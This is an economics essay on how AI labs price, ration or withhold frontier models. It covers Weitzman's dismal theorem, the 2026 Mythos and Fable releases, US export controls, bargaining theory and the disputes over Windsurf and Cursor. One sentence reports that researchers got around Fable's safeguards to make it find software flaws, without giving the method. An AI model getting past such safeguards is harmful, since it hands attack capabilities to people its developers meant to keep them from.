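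It is tempting to conclude that a whole unit is worth 100,000, or a thousand times what the buyer has. But the first sliver of a unit relieves the worst of the poverty, so later slivers are worth much less, and each payment also leaves the buyer poorer today. The most they would pay for the whole unit is the amount x at which the loss today equals the expected gain:

1/(100 − x) − 1/100 = 0.001 × (1/0.01 − 1/1.01).

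The right-hand side is about 0.099, so 1/(100 − x) is about 0.109. The buyer would be left with about 9.2 and would pay about 90.8.

The same calculation for other levels of consumption in the bad future gives the following results.

| Consumption in the bad future | Marginal rate | Most the buyer would pay for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 90.8 |
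| 0.001 | 10 million | 99.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 billion | 99.9 |

If the buyer would have nothing in the bad future, the marginal rate would be infinite. They would then pay any amount less than the full 100, because consuming nothing has a utility of minus infinity.

A buyer with an infinite marginal rate may also bid very little. Suppose the buyer's utility is the square root of consumption. Marginal utility is again infinite at zero, but consuming nothing is now only finitely bad. Faced with a 0.1% chance of having nothing, this buyer would pay 0.02 for a whole unit. So we can infer almost nothing about the price from an infinite marginal rate.

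### How much protection to buy

Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy*, objects to the dismal theorem on the grounds that an infinite marginal rate means people should buy some protection but doesn't determine how much. He points out that even people who care about the future as much as the present would never transfer more than half of what they have.

In Karp's example, consumption a century from now will either be the same as today or, with a small probability, zero. The marginal rate is infinite, as in Weitzman's theorem. Yet if the probability of zero is 10% and η is 2, Karp's equation gives a best transfer of about 17% of present consumption at a discount rate of 1% a year, and about 7% at 3%. If the probability is 5%, the best transfer at a 1% discount rate is about 13%. Karp concludes that discounting still matters under catastrophic risk, although some economists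 had thought it didn't.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the optimal amount to spend on protection is finite when Weitzman's rate applies. This is because once any appreciable amount reaches the worst future, consumption there is no longer zero, so an extra unit no longer has infinite value.

Whether the buyer can choose the quantity matters a great deal. In the worked case, suppose each unit delivered in the bad future costs one unit today. The buyer would buy about 3.06 units, even though the first sliver is worth 100,000 times its price. If the bad future meant having nothing, the rate they would pay for that first sliver would be infinite, but they would still buy only 3.07 units. A sole seller who offered a single unit, take it or leave it, could charge 90.8 for it. The per-unit seller is like the water utility described earlier, while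 the take-it-or-leave-it seller is like the owner of the only well in the desert.

### Nordhaus on the assumptions

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks the theorem's assumptions rarely hold. His paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concludes that they exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains that the theorem holds only if either the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk, and if marginal utility also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

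To show what is wrong with the last assumption, he imagines an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay this however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies clearly don't behave like this. An infinitely bad outcome violates the continuity axiom just as an infinitely good one does.

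Nordhaus also examined how fat the tail has been in practice, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. The probability of a disaster declined roughly as a power of its severity, and he took the exponent to be about 3. He concluded that the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

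This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from the probability of a fall of at least a given size, but his formula applies it to the probability density. Correcting for this lowers the threshold for η from 4 to 3. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so the usual η of 2 could reach the threshold. We also can't learn much from the record of countries that survived about the chance of a collapse that none of them would survive.

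### Millner's attempt to restore the result

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts that Karp's argument holds when people can be certain that what they give up will reach the future. He doubts that climate policy can offer this certainty, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a catastrophe could happen even after large cuts in emissions. He therefore assumes that spending changes the probabilities of future outcomes but does not guarantee any minimum.

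There are then three possibilities. The expected benefit of more spending may be finite at every level of spending, in which case there is a finite best amount to spend. It may be infinite up to some level and finite beyond it, in which case people should spend at least that much. Or it may be infinite at every level, in which case people should spend everything they have.

Which of these applies depends on the tail of the temperature distribution, the damage from warming and people's aversion to risk. Suppose the probability density of a large temperature rise T falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The expected benefit is finite only if g > 1 + γ(η − 1). Millner takes g = 2 from a model of how the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, and γ = 2 from a climate model by Nordhaus. η must then be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, it must be below 1.15.

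Physics may limit how much the Earth can warm by any given date, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. But Millner notes that under the usual damage formulas, people still have something to consume even if the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can fall to zero, any chance of this, however small, makes expected utility minus infinity when η is 1 or more.

Millner thus shows that the infinity doesn't depend on Weitzman's guaranteed transfer. But when expected utility is minus infinity no matter how much people spend, it gives them no reason to spend more, as with Pascal's wager.

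He finds the criticism of the utility function more convincing. A utility function can resemble Weitzman's at ordinary levels of consumption but have finite marginal utility at zero consumption. The marginal rate is then finite even with fat tails, though it can still be very large.

A government might face an infinite loss even if none of its citizens did. Millner gives an example in which each person's utility has a lower limit but total utility doesn't, because a few people are extremely averse to risk. This is a problem for a government that adds up everyone's utility, but less so for a market, where each person can bid only their own money.

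### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He treats an infinite marginal rate as equivalent to a willingness to give up all output, and he says real bids fall short of that. (The square-root example shows that this equivalence doesn't hold in general.) He mainly argues that removing the infinity leaves a large number whose size depends on obscure assumptions about the worst outcomes. He also notes that Nordhaus's own climate model uses a type of utility function that Nordhaus objects to.

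The worked case supports Weitzman here. Replacing the utility function −1/c with −1/(c + 1) lowers the marginal rate from 100,000 to 10, and the most the buyer would pay for one unit from 90.8 to 4.8. Yet for someone consuming about 100, the two functions imply nearly identical attitudes to risk, so it would be very hard to tell from people's everyday choices which one is right.

The amount they would buy at a price of one changes much less, from about 3.06 units to 2.1. So Karp and Weitzman can both be right: people can decide sensibly how much protection to buy, even though nobody can say with any confidence what the protection is worth in total.

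In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick tries to remove the infinity by changing how Weitzman measures losses. He objects that the logarithm of consumption poorly approximates the percentage change when losses are large. But Weitzman defines his variable as the logarithm, so it isn't an approximation. The infinity disappears because McKitrick assumes that losses can't exceed a fixed limit. If every change from a 95% loss to a 50% gain is equally likely, his formula gives a marginal rate of 0.133. Extending the worst loss to 99.9% raises the rate to about 6.7, or 50 times as much. Weitzman was worried about this dependence on an arbitrary cutoff.

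### What this implies for the price of AI

Weitzman mentions runaway computer systems in a list of other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions robotic enslavement, but none of these economists discusses the price of a valuable technology, so any conclusion about the price of AI is an inference from their arguments. The main inference is that a buyer could value the first small amount of access to AI at an infinite rate and still put a finite, even modest, price on full access.

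Jones found that people would accept much larger risks for longer lives than for riches, and willingness to pay shows a similar contrast. Someone with utility −1/c who consumes 100 today and expects to consume 100 in the future would give up at most 50 today for infinite future consumption. But the buyer in the worked case would give up 90.8 for a single unit that they have only a 0.1% chance of needing.

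When bids get this close to the buyers' budgets, they are a poor measure of value, as with the two drug companies that could each raise only $5 billion. In the table, the buyer who would otherwise have 0.0001 in the bad future gains ten times as much expected utility from one unit as the buyer who would have 0.001, yet their highest bids are 99.9 and 99.0. A third buyer, who has 200 today and would have 0.1 in the bad future, would gain only about 1/1,100 as much as the first but would pay up to 129, and so would win an auction for the unit. A lab that wanted to sell to whoever needed its model most would need information other than the bids.

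## Whether labs have sold, rationed or withheld their best models

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first customers for its most capable model by the software they maintained rather than by how much they would pay. OpenAI and Google also limited access to powerful models that year, and the US government intervened more than once. These cases help test the view that the best AI is worth more to its maker than any customer could pay. A case supports that view if the lab refused customers because it gained more from using the model itself or from keeping it away from competitors. We learn much less about what the model is worth to the lab if the lab refused them because it thought the model was dangerous, was obeying the government or lacked the computers to run it.

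### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and would then charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

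Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was too good at hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools, and it wanted better safeguards before it sold models of this class widely.

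A high price wouldn't have let defenders in and kept criminals out. Suppose a flaw in a payment system is worth $1 million to the company that runs it and $5 million to a criminal. The criminal can afford any price the company would pay. The volunteers who maintain open-source software could pay almost nothing, although millions of people rely on their code. The lab therefore has to check who is asking for access.

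Anthropic disappointed some willing buyers by restricting access to its latest model. According to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access quickly. Labs also benefit from restricting a model, according to the article. Rivals can't distill a model they can't use, and the lab can wait to add customers until it has the computers to serve them. Independent coding tools such as Cursor also become less attractive if they can't offer the newest model, which may push customers towards the lab's own tools.

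Computing capacity probably did matter. Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post, quoted by The Information, in which it called Mythos very expensive to serve and said the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". That spring the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, and officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, since 70 companies need far less capacity than the general public.

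A shortage of computers can't explain why Anthropic chose its customers individually, because it could have raised the price until demand matched its capacity. It was already charging five times the price of Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time.

Anthropic's next steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos was worth too much to sell. On June 2, it offered access to about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A lab that wanted to exploit such a lead would have kept the model to itself for as long as it could. A week later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on sale to everyone.

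Anthropic sold the new model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus, so the public could buy nearly everything the model did. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos to charge more to the customers who needed it most, Mythos should have cost more than Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists the same price for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2.

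An Anthropic executive told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company released Fable when it did because it was more confident in its safeguards. The dates make this a little harder to accept as the full explanation. On May 28, Anthropic had promised a wide release within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Yet in its June 2 announcement, Anthropic said that it and every other developer had "yet to develop" sufficiently robust safeguards. Around the same time, it confidentially filed to go public. If commercial pressure affected the release date, it seems to have led Anthropic to sell the model sooner.

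### What the public version left out

Fable 5 also passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic explained that the same skills can help design gene therapies or dangerous viruses, and admitted that the block was broader than it would have liked. Meanwhile, its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. They produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted, and Anthropic was investigating those candidates.

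In June 2026 most drug companies couldn't buy, at any price, an ability that Anthropic was using to look for drugs. This is close to what the withholding view predicts, because Anthropic got a head start even if its real reason was safety. But the head start was probably short. Anthropic planned to admit a few biomedical researchers and companies within weeks, and by December life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

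The limits on help with building AI fit the view better. After the protests over its secret restrictions, Anthropic made Fable refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Fable also has a classifier against distillation, which Anthropic says is for safety, because a rival could release the copy without safeguards. Whatever the motive, competitors would pay a lot for help with building AI or for the chance to distill Fable, and Anthropic won't sell them either. But these are a tiny part of what its customers want, so they support the claim only for particular uses, not for whole models.

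### Orders and requests from Washington

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg confirmed with an official that the department had sent the letter imposing the ban (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

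The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

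According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

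Here the seller and its customers wanted to trade and had already agreed on a price. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. The government was concerned about harm to other people. If a sale benefits the lab and its customer by $50 million but creates a risk that costs the rest of the country $200 million, the two will agree on a price, and the government has a reason to stop them. That risk could make a model too dangerous to sell even if its maker would rather sell it than withhold it.

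The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but hadn't expected limits this strict.

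The approved companies paid a set price and didn't have to outbid anyone. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Sol, the strongest version, at $5 and $30. The mid-sized Terra cost half as much as Sol and, according to OpenAI, half as much as GPT-5.5, so Sol cost the same as the model it replaced. In the same announcement, OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept the best tools from people who needed them, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

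Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release after more testing. A White House official replied that no permission was required and that companies alone decide when to release their models. In either case, OpenAI was trying to sell the model sooner.

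### Why labs limit use instead of raising prices

Labs also ration models that are on general sale. When Fable 5 launched, customers who paid by the token could use it straight away. Anthropic planned to include it in flat-fee subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers extra until the company had enough capacity to include it again. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they had to buy usage credits.

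The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that Claude became less reliable because Anthropic didn't have enough server capacity to meet demand. Anthropic limited use at busy times and moved business customers towards paying for what they used.

A lab that charges a flat fee needs some way to limit use. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another question, so they may keep asking even when the answer is worth almost nothing to them and still costs the lab money. The lab could charge for every question instead, but many people prefer a predictable bill. It could also raise the subscription fee, but this would drive away light users along with heavy ones.

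A lab may also want to keep customers who would lose an auction today. Suppose it has 1,000 hours of computing to sell this month and 100 subscribers who pay $200 each. If it limits each subscriber to ten hours, it takes in $20,000. Ten of the subscribers are businesses that would each pay $50 an hour for 100 hours, so the lab could instead sell them all 1,000 hours for $50,000. But if the other 90 then left for a rival, and each would have brought in $500 of profit later, the lab would gain $30,000 this month and lose $45,000 in later profit. Limits are the better choice here, especially if new computers will soon end the shortage.

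Labs both sell and ration access to their models. Customers who reach Anthropic's usage limit can buy credits if they want more access to Fable. OpenAI also limits usage on its subscription plans, and it left those limits unchanged when it added a new model in October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited number of customers while it added capacity.

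These limits are weak evidence for the withholding view, because they mostly apply to flat-rate plans. But the shortage of computing power is partly a lab's own choice, since it could run fewer experiments and serve more customers. If limits got tighter while a lab's total computing power grew faster than demand, the lab would probably be shifting computing power from customers to its own work. In early 2026, demand was growing so fast that Anthropic would have needed limits even without such a shift.

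### Models that nobody outside could buy

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in late October, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index. By December it was on Google Cloud's public price list. Such a short preview could be for testing, safety or lack of capacity, and it would be a poor way to exploit a model too valuable to sell.

The models behind some of the autumn's mathematical results are a better candidate, because customers could not buy them. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic also credited an internal Claude model with some of its results.

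That alone doesn't show that they were holding the models back. Every model is tested before it goes on sale, and a lab can use it to prove theorems in the meantime. Publishing the proofs also advertised the models, which makes more sense for a company that plans to sell them or raise money than for one that hopes to profit from them in secret.

OpenAI's announcement that week that it had built an "automated research intern" is more relevant. Most of the researchers interviewed in 2025 expected labs to keep this kind of AI, one that helps to build its successor, for themselves. But OpenAI also had a safety reason to go slowly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

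OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected withholding models in July 2026. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview quoted by Big Technology, and he called the concentration of power with AI terrifying. His company was competing for customers and preparing to go public, so this was easy for him to say, and he didn't say how soon everyone would get the technology. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 fits his words, but the company evidently makes an exception for the most dangerous abilities. It had given a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities only to vetted users, and Hart, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that Altman had planned a similar restriction for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

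### The delay before release

If labs are starting to value their own use of a model more than sales, they should be using models internally for longer before selling them. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for a few weeks when it announced the model on April 7, and the public got a model of that class nine weeks later, a delay of about three months. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before the June 26 preview, so its delay was at least six weeks, including the 13 days of government limits. Both delays may have been longer, because staff could have used the models earlier.

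On June 26, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on a hacking benchmark. Anthropic therefore had little time to exploit its lead before customers could get similar abilities elsewhere, which may be a large part of why it sold Fable when it did.

The gap between release to vetted customers and release to the general public has shortened. It was nine weeks for Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went on sale the same day. Since October, security teams have also been able to apply for access through a three-tier programme instead of waiting for an invitation.

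For the view that labs withhold their best models, the most important delay is the one before any outsider gets access. Two rough estimates are too few to tell whether that delay is growing. Frequent releases don't show that it is short, because a lab could release a new model every month and still use one internally that is always six months ahead. Measuring the delay requires knowing when a lab's staff first used each model for their own work, and labs have little reason to publish that date while they are competing with each other.

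## How a lab and a customer can divide a gain neither can estimate

Dario Amodei gave Patel two examples of how much the value of an AI's advice can vary. In the first, someone asks why their Mac isn't working, and the model tells them to restart it, as it has told ten million people before. Amodei thinks that might be worth a dollar or a few cents. In the second, a drug company asks about a molecule it is developing, and the model suggests moving a ring of atoms from one end of the molecule to the other. If the change works, he thinks the tokens in that reply could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

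Metered prices don't reflect this difference. At Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 2 cents in either case. Even if the model wrote ten million tokens of analysis before making its suggestion, the drug company would pay only about $400.

A lab can't charge more for the better advice, because nobody knows yet which advice is better. The company will learn whether the molecule works only after years of trials. Until then, the company and the lab have to agree on either a price for a chance of success or a rule for setting the price later.

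### Splitting the expected gain

Economists often analyse such negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from what each party would get without a deal. Nash showed that the parties will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that starting point if four conditions hold: they leave no possible gain unclaimed, parties in identical positions get identical results, the units for measuring each party's utility don't affect the agreement, and removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't affect it either.

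Suppose a lab's model has a 1% chance of finding a drug worth $10 billion to a drug company, after the cost of trials and manufacturing. The search costs the lab $1 million. If both care only about their average profit, the company would pay up to 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. At a price of p million dollars, the lab gains p − 1 and the company gains 100 − p. The product (p − 1)(100 − p) is largest when p is 50.5, halfway between the lab's minimum and the company's maximum. Each side then gains $49.5 million.

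The alternatives change the price a great deal, although the drug and the chance of finding it stay the same.

| Situation | Lab's minimum | Company's maximum | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an alternative | $1 million | $100 million | $50.5 million |
| A free rival model gives a 0.8% chance | $1 million | $20 million | $10.5 million |
| The lab could earn $60 million by using the model itself | $61 million | $100 million | $80.5 million |
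| The lab could earn more than $99 million by using the model itself | over $100 million | $100 million | no sale |

With the free rival model, the company already has a chance worth $80 million, so the better model adds only $20 million. In the last two cases the company has no alternative, and the lab has to give up its own project to make the sale. The lab therefore wants the price to cover its lost profit as well as the $1 million cost of the search.

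An even split is only a starting assumption. A lab that badly needs revenue might settle for a tenth of the joint gain, which would lower the first price to $10.9 million.

The price also depends on whether the parties can use their alternatives while they negotiate. Nash's formula fits a company that is already using the free model and loses little by waiting. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky analysed alternatives that a party gets only by walking out. If the company could get $80 million that way, the lab would only have to match it, so the price would be $20 million instead of the $10.5 million given by Nash's formula. Similarly, a lab that could earn $60 million by walking out would get $61 million instead of $80.5 million. The two analyses agree on when there is no sale.

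### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The two sides can agree on a sale even if neither knows the chance of success. If both think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, and the price is still $50.5 million. The company will probably lose this money, because 99 out of 100 searches fail. A large company could spread the risk by paying for 100 separate searches, but it would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

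Disagreement about the odds is a bigger problem. Suppose the lab thinks its model has a 2% chance of finding the drug, while the company thinks the chance is 0.3% and will pay at most $30 million. If the lab could earn $35 million from another project, it won't accept less than $36 million, so no fixed price will be acceptable to both.

A royalty could solve this. Suppose the company pays nothing up front and gives the lab 20% of the drug's profit. The lab expects to receive 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, while the company expects to pay 0.3% of $2 billion, or $6 million. Both prefer this to no deal, so they can sign without agreeing on the odds.

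Offering to work for a royalty also shows a customer who can't judge the lab's claims that the lab believes in its model. A lab that knew the chance was only 0.01% would expect $200,000 from the same 20% royalty, which is less than the search would cost, so it would rather sell tokens.

### Paying for an idea before seeing it

A lab could instead find the molecule first and then sell it. But Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The drug company can't check the lab's molecule without seeing its structure, and once it has seen the structure, it can make the drug.

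A patent would let the lab show the molecule and sue anyone who copied it. Patents work reasonably well for new molecules, but much less well for a promising line of research, a trading idea or a better way to run a factory. For these, the seller has to rely on confidentiality agreements, its reputation or payment in advance.

Token pricing avoids Arrow's paradox because the customer pays for the work instead of the idea, but the customer must guess whether the work will produce anything valuable. A drug company can test a model on problems its own scientists have already solved to get some idea of the odds. But the model may have learned the published answers in training, so its success on old problems may exaggerate its ability to solve new ones.

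The company also has secrets to protect. Suppose its unpublished data raises the model's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The data then accounts for $90 million of the $100 million expected gain, and the company has to show that data to the lab's model to get good advice. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that companies are increasingly wary of sending their intellectual property in prompts, and that strict rules against retaining their data are becoming part of the negotiation.

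AI might eventually make Arrow's paradox less severe. A buyer's AI agent could inspect an idea inside a sealed computer, report only its estimate of the idea's value, and then lose its memory of the idea if no sale followed. This would work only if the seller trusted that the computer was sealed and the buyer trusted the agent's estimate.

### Reopening the deal

Even with a patent, a lab takes a risk if it searches before agreeing on a price. If it finds the molecule, it and the company bargain over $10 billion, and each gets half. A 1% chance of $5 billion is worth $50 million, so a $1 million search is still a good investment. But if the search costs $60 million, the lab loses $10 million on average, because the company has no reason to reimburse money the lab has already spent. The lab won't search, even though the expected combined gain of $100 million is well above the cost.

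Economists call it hold-up when one side makes an investment it can't recover and the other uses this to get better terms. A contract that covered every circumstance would prevent it, but nobody can write one. A two-year agreement for AI would have to cover models that don't exist yet, at prices nobody can predict, for uses that neither side has thought of.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, argued that when two parties face a situation their contract doesn't cover, the owner of the asset decides what happens to it. A lab owns its model, so unless the contract forbids it, the lab can raise the price, retire the version a customer relies on, or stop serving that customer.

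Suppose a drug company could spend $30 million rebuilding its research around one lab's model and get $50 million in return. If the contract doesn't fix the future price, the lab can wait until the company has finished rebuilding and then bargain over the whole $50 million. An even split would leave the company with $25 million, $5 million less than it spent, so a company that foresees this won't invest.

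An open-weight model might bring in only $40 million after the same $30 million investment, but the company can keep running its own copy without a lab's permission. The company makes $10 million and is better off with the worse model. The leading lab loses a customer, so it too has a reason to promise stable prices, if it can make the promise binding.

Grossman, Hart and Moore would give ownership to whoever makes the investments that matter most. This is hard to apply to AI, because a lab can't give each customer control of the same model without losing control itself. Customers have cheaper protections, such as long contracts and software that can switch between models.

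Labs are exposed to hold-up too. Peterson cites Reuters' reporting that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, about 80% of which it either can't cancel or must pay regardless of use. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contract. Once Anthropic has committed to the computers, these customers can ask for lower prices, knowing that an idle computer earns nothing. A single customer has little leverage while computing is scarce, but a glut would give every customer much more.

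### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool. Windsurf's announcement, now Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), says the company got less than a week's notice. Windsurf had other suppliers of Claude, but they couldn't replace that capacity at such short notice. It removed direct access to the affected models for free users and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity".

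Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing capacity and said Anthropic wanted to focus on lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf instead. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

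Anthropic objected to the expected buyer, but there is no sign that it demanded more money, so this wasn't hold-up in the strict sense. A company deciding whether to build on a lab's model should still worry about both a price rise and a change of owner, and the change of owner is harder to plan for. The customers who had organised their work around Claude in Windsurf had no say in the sale.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor, another coding tool, did provide for a change of owner, giving OpenAI a limited time to cancel afterward. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract. It proposed to stop supplying its models on November 12, which it said gave Cursor the most notice the contract allowed, and refused to supply future models, including the forthcoming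 Astra.

OpenAI said it refused because it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to refuse. Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 together in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

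Cursor was in a much better position than Windsurf had been, because it had 11 weeks' notice and its own model. According to Tunguz's summary of Cursor's response, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic had offered more capacity the same day. The law was less help because, as Constantin points out, Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier cuts them off.

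OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On December 2, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement to keep OpenAI's models in the tool, by then called Grok Build. *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the deal covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) also describes the agreement as a reversal of the August plan.

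Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the threat to get a better price, got stronger guarantees against copying, or decided that the business was worth keeping. But the reversal counts against Tunguz's claim in late August that "access, not price, is the new scarcity at the frontier", because at least in this case, OpenAI found terms it could accept three months after publicly saying it couldn't trust the buyer.

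### Customers who might build a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones, and OpenAI considers xAI's terms similar. Such a clause can allow a sale that would otherwise be too risky for the lab. Suppose a customer gains $80 million from a model, but could also use the outputs to build a rival that would cost the lab $200 million. The lab won't sell without the clause, but if the clause always works, any price between the lab's other costs and $80 million benefits both.

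But a lab that sells to someone else can't easily see what happens to the outputs. If the clause prevents copying only 70% of the time, the lab still expects to lose 30% of $200 million, or $60 million. Because the lab can't tell which customers plan to copy, it will want at least $60 million plus its costs even from a customer who doesn't.

Musk's admission shows how weak such a clause can be. OpenAI became certain of the violation because he was testifying under oath, which few customers ever do. By then xAI had already used the outputs, and although a court can award damages, it can't remove what a model has learned from them.

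A ban on competing models also leaves customers exposed to changes in the lab's business. A drug company that trains a small chemistry model on a lab's outputs might become a competitor if the lab starts selling its own chemistry model. Labs are moving in this direction. Peterson lists Anthropic's reported purchase of Coefficient Bio, a biotech startup, and its teams working on drug and enzyme discovery. If the contract doesn't define competition carefully, a customer could break it without changing its own behavior.

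### OpenAI's interest in royalties

OpenAI has been the most open about wanting a share of its customers' gains. In January, its chief financial officer predicted in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that AI's spread into drug discovery, energy and finance would bring new ways to charge. Friar listed licensing, agreements based on intellectual property, and outcome-based pricing, which ties payment to the result the AI helps produce. At Davos that month, she suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug its technology helped discover, The Information reported.

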